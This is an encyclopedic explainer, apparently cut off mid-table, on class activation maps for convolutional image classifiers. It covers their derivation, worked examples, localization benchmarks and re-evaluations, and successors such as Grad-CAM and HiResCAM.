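# Class Activation Mapping and the heat maps that explain image classifiers

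## What is a class activation map and how is it computed?

A class activation map (CAM) is a heat map laid over a picture to show which parts raised an image classifier's score for one chosen class. On a photograph of someone felling a tree, the map for "cutting trees" is hottest over the chainsaw. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced and named the method. All five authors worked at MIT and presented the paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2016.

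The maps are used mainly for explanation and for weakly supervised localization. As an explanation, a CAM is a kind of saliency map, the general term for any heat map that marks the parts of an input said to matter to a model's output. Weakly supervised localization means finding where an object is with a model trained only on labels for whole images, such as "dog". These labels are much cheaper than the training data for an ordinary object detector, which requires people to draw boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures. *Is object localization for free?* (Oquab, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) describes drawing these boxes as expensive and often subjective.

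### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small learned filters over it, layer after layer. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the network replaces any negative result with zero. The grid of results for one filter is a feature map, and each position in the grid is a cell. The next layer's filters slide over the whole stack of feature maps in the same way. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids.

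*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a typical network of the period. The network's first layer turned a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells, and its last convolutional layer produced 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells. Second-layer filters responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer filters to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. A feature map from the last convolutional layer is therefore a coarse record of where a fairly meaningful pattern occurs.

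From these maps the network has to produce one number per class, the class score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With $S_c$ for the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Early designs used fully connected layers to turn feature maps into class scores. These designs join the values from all the maps into one long list (9,216 numbers in Zeiler and Fergus's network) and pass it through several layers in which every output depends on every input. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) wrote that these layers act as a black box between the feature maps and the classes, and that they tend to overfit, meaning they fit the training images too closely and do worse on new ones.

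Lin and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all cells. The last layer of their network had exactly one feature map per class, so the average of the "dog" map was the dog score. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, this network misclassified 10.41% of the test images, against 11.59% for the same network with a fully connected layer. Adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly sets inputs to zero during training, reduced the fully connected network's error to 10.88%. Lin and colleagues wanted better classification and a more readable network, and finding objects was at most a side benefit.

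### Saliency methods before 2016

Researchers had been trying to visualize what happens inside a CNN for only about two years when CAM appeared. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first attempts to 2013, with Zeiler and Fergus a month ahead of a group at Oxford.

Zeiler and Fergus described two techniques. In the first, which they called deconvolution, they kept a single activation in some layer, set the rest of the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels to recover the pattern that had caused the activation. In the second, occlusion, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's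 answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

In another of their examples, a picture of a car, the last-layer feature map with the strongest response picked out lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature map matters to the class, so any heat map for a class needs some way to weight the feature maps by their importance to that class.

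Occlusion is slow because the network has to run again for every position of the square. The Oxford group of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman needed only one backward pass in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, which measures how much the score changes for a small change in each pixel. They took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels as the pixel's saliency. They also used these maps to locate objects. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they let the marked region spread to pixels of similar colour before drawing a box.

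Before CAM, the MIT group had found that a network trained to distinguish scenes also learns to detect objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reports that a network trained on 205 kinds of scene develops filters that act as object detectors, even though it was trained without object labels. In one experiment, the group removed labelled objects from pictures, least important first, until the network was about to misclassify the scene. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, and paintings remained in 81% of art galleries. The convolutional layers therefore held information about where things are, but the fully connected layers on top made it hard to see which filters counted towards which class.

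Oquab and colleagues instead had their network output a grid of scores for each class, with one score for each position of a sliding window. The image's score for the class was the maximum over the grid (global max pooling), and the position of that maximum served as the predicted location. On Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs, the predicted points were about as good as those of R-CNN, a detector trained with boxes (an average precision of 74.5 against 74.8). The maximum tended to fall on a distinctive part of the object, such as an aeroplane's propeller, and Oquab and colleagues say that the network finds the approximate locations of objects but not their extent.

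The novelty of CAM is fairly narrow, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They write that global average pooling is "not a novel technique", and claim as their contribution the observation that it can be used for accurate localization. Lin and colleagues had partly anticipated this in *Network In Network*. They printed some of their per-class feature maps for CIFAR-10, noted that the strongest responses fell roughly where the object was, and suggested object detection as a next step, but did not measure how well it worked. Their design also reserved one feature map for each class, whereas in CAM the classes share a set of feature maps and each class has its own learned weights over them. The arrangement in *Network In Network* is the special case in which each class has weight one on its own map and zero on all the others.

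Zhou and colleagues also prefer average pooling to max pooling because every weak cell lowers the average, so training encourages the network to respond to all the recognizable parts of an object. With max pooling, one strong response is enough for a high score, and weak responses elsewhere don't lower it. Average pooling performed modestly better in their localization tests.

### The derivation

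Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the last convolutional layer. Pooling collapses each map into one number:

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

A linear layer then multiplies each pooled number by a weight and adds up the results. The weight $w_k^c$, which the network learns in training, sets how much pattern $k$ counts for class $c$, or against it if the weight is negative. The class score is

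$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

This involves only additions and multiplications by constants, so the two sums can change places:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The inner sum now has one value for each position. That grid of values is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

To compute a class score, the network pools each feature map and then takes a weighted sum of the results. CAM applies the same weights to the feature maps without pooling them, which gives a value for each cell of the map. Because the order of pooling and weighting doesn't change the total, these values add up to the class score, $S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$, and each value is that cell's exact contribution to the score. Computing the map takes one forward pass through the network and a weighted sum.

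Zhou and colleagues simplify the formulas in two ways. First, they describe average pooling but write a sum, leaving out the division by the number of cells. Dividing would shrink every cell's contribution by the same factor, so the heat map would look the same, and the score would be the average of the cells instead of their total. Second, they leave out the bias, a constant that a linear layer normally adds to each class score regardless of the image. They report that setting it to zero has little to no effect on classification. In a network that keeps its biases, the map accounts for the score minus the bias, because the bias doesn't come from any location in the image.

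Suppose, for example, that the last convolutional layer produces two feature maps, each two by two cells. The first map has a value of 4 in the top left cell, the second has a value of 2 in the bottom right cell, and all other cells are 0. The class "dog" has weights 2 and −1 on the two maps, and "cat" has −1 and 3.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM for "dog" | CAM for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
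| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The network computes the dog score using only the sums of the feature maps: 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. The cells of the dog map add up to the same score, 8 − 2 = 6, and also show where it comes from. All the support comes from the top left corner, and the bottom right corner subtracts a little. The same feature maps give a nearly opposite map for "cat", with a score of 2. Zhou and colleagues show a similar contrast in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

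A CAM breaks down the score of one class alone, whereas the probability depends on how the scores compare. The cat map's hottest cell has a value of 6, not far below the dog map's 8, but softmax would give "dog" about 98% if these were the only two classes. A display that stretches each map over the full range of colours would make the two look equally convincing. Subtracting the cat map from the dog map shows which regions decided between the two classes. The result is 12 in the top left and −8 in the bottom right, which add up to 4, the gap between the two scores.

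The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image and lay it over the picture. For an image 224 pixels wide and a map of 14 by 14 cells, each cell lies over a patch 16 pixels wide. Interpolating between the 196 values produces the smooth blobs seen in published examples but adds no detail.

### Which networks qualify

The sums can be swapped only because just pooling and a single linear layer separate the last feature maps from the class scores. If a conventional fully connected layer, which sets negative results to zero, were added in between, the score would no longer split into separate contributions from the cells. Grad-CAM, a later method, avoids this restriction by deriving the weights from gradients.

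What comes after the linear layer matters less. Zhou and colleagues note that the technique applies equally to regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a class. The weights also don't have to come from the original training. For several demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues kept a network trained on object categories, fitted a new linear classifier to its pooled features for another task, and drew the maps with that classifier's weights. The chainsaw example was made this way, using a network trained on objects rather than actions.

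Zhou and colleagues started from three well-known networks. Two of them, AlexNet and VGG, did not meet the condition because they ended in fully connected layers. The team cut AlexNet off after its fifth convolutional layer, which left feature maps of 13 by 13 cells, and VGG after its last convolutional layer, which left 14 by 14. The third network, GoogLeNet, already had global average pooling, but over a grid of only 7 by 7. The team had found that finer grids localize better, so they removed its upper layers as well and got 14 by 14. They added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of size 3 by 3 to each shortened network, followed by global average pooling, the linear layer and softmax. They then retrained the modified networks on the 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, the standard benchmark of the time.

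So the map explains the modified network rather than the original. In VGG's case, the modified network is much smaller and, in most cases, slightly less accurate. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) report that the change removes 90% of VGG's parameters. The problem has shrunk because ResNet, DenseNet and other later CNNs already use global average pooling and a single linear layer, so they need no modification to produce a CAM.

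### What a cell covers

The cells add up to the score in the last layer of the network, but their connection to the pixels of the image is less exact. Zhou and colleagues offer this connection as an intuition. They expect each filter to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given cell. A cell's receptive field is usually far larger than the patch directly beneath it, although laying the map over the photograph suggests that the cell reflects just that patch.

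*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives a formula for the size of the receptive field from the network's design. Each layer widens the field by one less than its filter width, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the grid it works on. The formula gives 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. The paper notes that in recent networks the field usually covers the entire image.

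The formula also gives the receptive field for the VGG network that Zhou and colleagues modified. The figure of 212 pixels includes a final pooling step that they removed, and without it the receptive field is 196 pixels wide. The layer they added has filters three cells wide and works on cells 16 pixels apart, so it adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels. The total is 228 pixels, slightly more than the width of the usual 224-pixel input. A cell near the middle of the map covers a patch only 16 pixels across, but its value can in principle depend on almost any pixel in the image.

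In practice, pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the cell more because they have more paths through the network to it, as Araujo and colleagues explain. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence falls off in a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou and colleagues at MIT had measured the effective field directly in a 2014 study of scene networks. They pasted small patches of random pixels over an image at about 5,000 positions, recorded how much each patch changed a filter's response, and averaged the results over the images that activated the filter most. For the last pooled layer of an AlexNet-type network, the measured field was about 70 pixels across, compared with a theoretical 195.

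That is only partly reassuring, because neighbouring cells in that layer are 32 pixels apart. Even the measured field is therefore more than twice as wide as the patch a heat map would assign to the cell, and covers roughly five times its area. The measurement is also an average, so in some images something far away may have strongly affected the cell's value. A CAM will usually be hot in about the right place, but its outline may be off by tens of pixels, and a cell over a patch of grass may be hot because of the dog standing next to it.

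## How well do class activation maps locate objects?

Localization tests usually compare boxes, so researchers must first convert a CAM into a box. Zhou and colleagues keep the parts of the enlarged map above 20% of its maximum value and draw the tightest box around the largest connected region.

The ImageNet challenge counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A predicted box that lies inside the true one and covers 40% of it has an IoU of 0.4 and fails. Under the top-5 rule, a system submits five guesses, each a class with a box, and the image counts as an error unless at least one guess has both the right class and a correct box.

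### The 2016 results

The table gives the top-5 localization errors, in percent, that Zhou and colleagues reported. They measured some methods only on the validation images. The figures for networks trained with bounding boxes are from the challenge's test set.

| Method | Trained with boxes | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, GoogLeNet with average pooling | No | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| The same, with hand-tuned box selection | No | – | 37.1 |
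| CAM, GoogLeNet with max pooling | No | 45.3 | – |
| CAM, unmodified GoogLeNet (7 by 7 grid) | No | 49.3 | – |
| Pixel gradients, GoogLeNet | No | 50.6 | – |
| AlexNet | Yes | – | 34.2 |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | – | 26.7 |

The 43.0% error includes classification mistakes. For 13.2% of the validation images, the right class was not among the network's five guesses, so no box could count as correct. When the right class was among them, its box was accurate enough about two-thirds of the time.

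In the paper's abstract, Zhou and colleagues describe CAM's 37.1% error as remarkably close to AlexNet's 34.2%. This comparison favors CAM for two reasons. First, the 37.1% depends on a rule the team found by trial and error on the validation set, which submits a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. Without that rule, the error is 42.9%. Second, AlexNet is a weaker classifier than GoogLeNet, the network behind CAM's result. AlexNet's top five guesses miss the right class for 19.5% of validation images, and these mistakes count toward its localization error. Using GoogLeNet for both methods removes most of this difference. Training GoogLeNet with boxes then gives an error of 26.7%, more than ten points better than CAM even with the hand-tuned rule, and Zhou and colleagues concede that there is a long way to go.

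Average pooling gave a localization error about two points lower than max pooling, as Zhou and colleagues had expected, with nearly equal classification accuracy. The finer grid seems to have mattered more. GoogLeNet with its original 7 by 7 grid classified better than the modified version, but its localization error was 6.3 points higher. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher error to the coarse grid, but the modified network also lacked some of the original layers and had one new layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grid's effect.

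The modifications reduced accuracy. Top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, which had relied most on its fully connected layers. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%.

The team also tried the maps on CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A linear classifier on the network's pooled features identified the species in 63.0% of test images. When the team cropped every picture to the box from its CAM and extracted the features again, accuracy rose to 67.8%. Hand-drawn boxes gave 70.5%, so the automatic crops achieved well over half of the possible gain. Yet only 41.0% of the CAM boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 (chance was 5.5%). A crop can evidently help a classifier without closely fitting the bird, presumably because it keeps the parts that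 distinguish one species from another.

### Why the boxes come out too small

The standard complaint about CAM is that it marks only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same birds, using Grad-CAM, which produces nearly the same map as CAM on this network. The hottest point fell inside the bird's box in 96.6% of images. The maps were much worse at showing the bird's full extent, and boxes drawn from them overlapped the bird's box enough to pass only 58.4% of the time, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

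In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) describe two causes. The first is the pooling step. Suppose one filter responds to heads with a value of 1 in 4 cells, and another responds to plumage with a value of 1 in 40 cells. After average pooling, the plumage filter's output is ten times the head filter's. If the head is equally important for naming the species, training has to give the head filter ten times the weight, which makes each head cell in the CAM ten times as hot as each plumage cell. The plumage is then at 10% of the maximum, below the 20% threshold, so the box covers only the head. Average pooling encourages wider responses than max pooling does, but it also makes small, informative parts disproportionately hot.

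The second cause is negative weights. Some feature maps that count against a class are active on the less distinctive parts of the object, and they lower the CAM's values there.

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed a series of methods to widen the maps, most of which make the distinctive part unavailable during training so that the network has to use others:

- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images.
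- ACoL adds a second classifier that sees the feature maps with the first one's hottest region erased.
- ADL erases the hottest region of an internal layer at random moments.
- CutMix pastes patches of one image into another and mixes the labels to match.
- SPG turns the network's own confident regions into rough foreground and background masks and trains on those.

Reported results improved quickly. The best top-1 localization accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on the birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

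### The 2020 re-evaluation

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested the methods under the same conditions in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, and most of that progress disappeared. They found two problems with the earlier comparisons.

One was the threshold. Some papers kept CAM's 20%, CutMix used 15%, and SPG searched for the best value. A fixed threshold favours methods that produce flatter maps. In the bird example above, a method that raised the plumage from 10% to 25% of the maximum would box the whole bird at the 20% threshold. Plain CAM would draw the same box at a threshold of 5%.

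The other problem was how researchers tuned the newer methods. They had chosen settings, such as how much to erase and how often, by checking results against box labels, in some cases those of the test set. Methods that were supposed to learn from image labels alone therefore also relied on box labels, to a degree that differed from paper to paper.

Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of images with location labels, separate from the test images. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on every pairing of three networks and three datasets, which took about 9,000 hours of GPU time in all. They scored the boxes at the threshold that worked best for each method, and they supplied the correct class so that classification mistakes no longer affected the scores. The scores for ImageNet and the bird dataset are the percentage of boxes with an IoU of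 at least 0.5. For OpenImages, which has object outlines, the score measures how well the map separates object pixels from the rest.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds (CUB) | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
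| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Centre baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The rows for the five successors show the difference from CAM, averaged over the three networks. None improves on CAM by more than 0.2 points overall. On ImageNet with an Inception network, SPG's lead over CAM shrank from 2.0 points in earlier papers (64.7% against 62.7%) to 0.2 points under the common protocol (65.5% against 65.3%).

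The baselines in the bottom two rows make all the methods, including CAM, look less impressive. The centre baseline ignores the image and always puts a round blob in the middle. It finds the object in 52.5% of ImageNet pictures, because photographers tend to centre their subjects, and CAM beats it there by 11 points. The few-shot baseline trains a simple localizer on the location-labelled images that the other methods used for tuning. It reached 92.0% on the birds with about five labelled images per species. To beat CAM, it needed only one or two per class on the birds and OpenImages, and eight to ten on ImageNet. Anyone who can label a few boxes per class should probably train on them, as Choe and colleagues suggest.

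The re-evaluation also has weaknesses. Choe and colleagues trained all methods for the same time, which was shorter than in ADL's original experiments, and ADL classified less accurately as a result. They also scored each network at the point in training when it localized best, but later decided that early peaks in localization were mostly noise. When they repeated the test with fully trained networks and a stricter score, all five successors scored below CAM on average, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) rejects hand-drawn boxes even for tuning, and recommends choosing models and thresholds with rough boxes from existing automatic tools instead.

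### Ducks and water

Choe and colleagues also argue that image labels alone aren't enough to determine where an object ends, however good the classifier is. Their example is a duck on a lake. Suppose a training set contains ducks photographed swimming and gulls photographed on the beach. Of 100 patches showing webbed feet, 20 come from duck pictures. Of 1,000 patches showing water, 900 come from duck pictures. The probability of "duck" is then 20% given feet and 90% given water.

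A classifier that has learned these probabilities perfectly will give the water a higher duck score than the duck's feet, so any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. Choe and colleagues prove more generally that when a score map shows the true probability of the class for each patch, a threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

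If a classifier uses water to recognize ducks, a map that highlights the lake correctly shows what the classifier used, even though it fails to locate the duck. The remedy is to change the training data, for example by adding more pictures of lakes without ducks. Choe and colleagues suspect that the bird dataset has a related problem. Because every picture contains a bird, the network only has to learn to tell one bird from another, not to tell birds from the background.

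The same reasoning limits what box scores can show about explanations. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) criticize the 2016 evaluation, arguing that if the network used the background, the method with the lower localization score might explain its decision better. Testing that requires experiments on the network itself, not just comparison with hand-drawn boxes.

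### Localization from image labels in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks have reduced the problem of small boxes, at least for birds. Yasuki and Taki applied plain CAM to RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 cells wide, and 90.99% of the boxes passed, against 73.2% for ResNet in the re-evaluation. They attribute the improvement to feature maps that cover the whole bird, and found no consistent link between the scores and the size of the receptive field. However, 90.99% was the best of many results, and other versions of RepLKNet, with different pre-training and image sizes, scored between 56% and 87%. The advantage seems to disappear on ImageNet, where CAMs from RepLKNet's positively weighted feature maps scored 60.1%, below the average for plain CAM in 2020.

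Other work keeps an ordinary classifier and changes how the map is made. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) combines gradients from several layers and spreads them over regions with similar features, so that the map follows the edges of objects. With a standard VGG network and a threshold of 35%, it reached 51.7% top-1 localization accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.8% for the VGG version of CAM in 2016. Averaged over all thresholds, its accuracy drops to 35.5%, so the choice of threshold still matters a great deal.

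The highest scores come from systems that add a large pre-trained model. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) uses DINOv2, a vision transformer (a network that relates all patches of an image to one another) trained on 142 million unlabeled images. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small module on top to divide each image into foreground, background and ambiguous regions. Given the correct class, 77.9% of its boxes on ImageNet and 98.5% on the birds reach an IoU of 0.5. *TeD-Loc* (2025), which transfers information from text to the localizer, had already reached 98.7% on the birds. At this threshold, the bird benchmark is close to solved, unlike ImageNet.

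Sabaghi and Oramas list CAM at 59.0% and 55.1% on the two datasets, but these older figures for a VGG network exaggerate the progress. Choe and colleagues measured 61.1% and 71.1% for VGG with well-chosen thresholds. Much of the remaining gain comes from pre-training. The same module scores 71.7% on ImageNet when DINOv2 is replaced with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

Some of these systems also arguably learn from more than image labels. *Pro2SAM* (2025) trains only on image labels but gets its outlines from the Segment Anything Model, and Cai and Abhayaratne object that this model learned from over a billion object masks. Liang and colleagues openly use boxes, and with one for every training image they raised their ResNet-50's score on the birds from 58.4% to 71.5% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Boxes taken from the wrong images still gave about a quarter of that gain. Training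 the map itself to match the boxes raised the score to 76.9% but lowered classification accuracy by about one point.

TriLite produces better boxes, but its maps can't show why the classifier chose one class over another, because its localization module works separately from the classifier and shows where the main object is without regard to class. Separating the two hasn't removed the duck problem either. Sabaghi and Oramas report that for classes such as basketball and skis, the map sometimes covers a large part of the surroundings instead of the object.

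## How do Grad-CAM and later methods produce maps for other networks?

A CAM needs one weight for each feature map and class. A network such as VGG, which ends in several fully connected layers, has no such weights, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) derived the weights from gradients, which can be computed for any trained CNN. They presented the method at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2017.

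### Gradients in place of weights

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is. After an ordinary forward pass, a backward pass from the class score to the last convolutional layer gives the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of feature map $k$ gives the map's weight for class $c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

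The remaining steps are the same as in CAM, except that Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero:

$$G_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

On a network that CAM can already handle, the two methods agree. With the division by the number of cells written out, the class score there is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Raising any one cell of feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, averaging leaves it unchanged, and $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. It follows that

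$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z} M_c(x,y)$$

The factor $1/Z$ disappears when software rescales the map for display, which leaves the CAM with its negative cells set to zero. In the earlier dog and cat example, the 8 in the top left of the dog map stays, but the −2 in the bottom right becomes 0, so the cells no longer add up to the score of 6.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. In one of their tests, keeping negative values raised the top-1 localization error from 59.7% to 75.0%. This effect is surprisingly large for ImageNet, where most pictures contain only one class, and some of it may come from how negative values interact with the threshold for drawing boxes.

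The table compares the methods on VGG-16, with errors in percent. The top-1 rule allows one guess instead of five.

| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original network | 56.5 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| CAM, modified network | 57.2 | 45.1 | 33.4 |
| Pixel gradients, original network | 61.1 | 51.5 | 30.4 |

Grad-CAM's small lead in the first column comes from the better classifier. When the original network named the right class, about 62% of its Grad-CAM boxes were accurate enough, compared with 64% for CAM on the modified network. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) reports a wider gap on the same two kinds of network. Given the correct class, 59.5% of CAM's boxes were accurate enough, compared with 49.0% of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it works without retraining the network or making it less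 accurate.

### Guided Grad-CAM, captions and questions

A Grad-CAM map for VGG has only 14 by 14 cells, so it can locate a cat but can't show whether the network responded to its stripes or its ears. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an earlier method that computes gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones at each layer. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines, but they look nearly the same whichever class it starts from.

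Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, eyes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog beside it. Almost all the information about the class comes from the coarse map, so the fine lines inside the hot region aren't good evidence that those details favoured one class over another.

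Grad-CAM needs only a number to differentiate, and that number doesn't have to be a class score. For a system that writes captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of the whole caption. In one photograph, the map covered the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption but not the woman nearby, whom the caption left out. For a system that answers questions about pictures, they used the score of an answer. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

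Measurements on these tasks were less impressive than the examples. In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for single words of captions on 1,000 images, and the hottest point fell on the right kind of object 30.0% of the time. For question answering, the maps correlated only weakly with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, compared with zero for chance.

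### What averaging loses

Averaging the gradient loses no information on a CAM network, because all the cells of a feature map have the same gradient. In other networks, the gradient can vary from cell to cell. For example, a network that feeds its last feature maps into a single fully connected layer without pooling learns a separate weight for every cell.

Suppose such a network has one 2×2 feature map, with a value of 4 in the top left, 2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The class weight is 2 for the top left cell and 0 for the others. The gradient of the class score with respect to each cell is that cell's weight, so the average gradient over the four cells is 0.5.

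| Cell | Feature map | Weight | True contribution to the score | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score of 8 depends only on the top left, but Grad-CAM still makes the bottom right cell half as hot as the hottest one. Grad-CAM applies a single weight to the whole feature map, so it can only reproduce the map's pattern, or invert it if the weight is negative.

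Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} \, f_k(x,y)$$

In the example, this gives 8 in the top left and 0 everywhere else. Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact for any CNN that ends in one fully connected layer, if the feature maps come from the last convolutional layer. Each cell then shows its contribution to the class score, and the cells add up to the score minus the bias. The proof also covers CAM networks such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, on which CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map if negative values are treated alike. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully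 connected layers, such as the original VGG, or maps drawn from earlier layers. Even where it applies, it only establishes how much each cell contributes, and a cell's value can still depend on distant pixels.

Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling on the Pascal VOC photographs, then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for the ResNet version. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM as the bigger map 71% of the time and HiResCAM 14%. Although Grad-CAM reflects the network's calculation less accurately, it also overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

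The difference could mislead a doctor. Draelos and Carin give examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on CAM and its relatives. Most of the methods take a weighted sum of feature maps,

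$$L_c(x,y) = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

where $h$ usually sets negative values to zero. They differ mainly in how they choose the weights $\alpha_k^c$. One motive for replacing Grad-CAM's weights is that a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. If a feature has already pushed the output to a level where it barely responds any more, the gradient is close to zero even though the feature was important.

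The run times below are multiples of Grad-CAM's. They come from *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026), which averages run times over ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3 and does not include one for Eigen-CAM.

| Method | Weight of a feature map | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted combination of the positive gradients | 1.2 |
| LayerCAM | A separate weight for each cell: its gradient if positive, otherwise zero | 2.3 |
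| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map serves as a mask over the image | 69 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the class score when the feature map is set to zero | 64 |
| Eigen-CAM | Share in the main pattern common to the feature maps, regardless of class | – |

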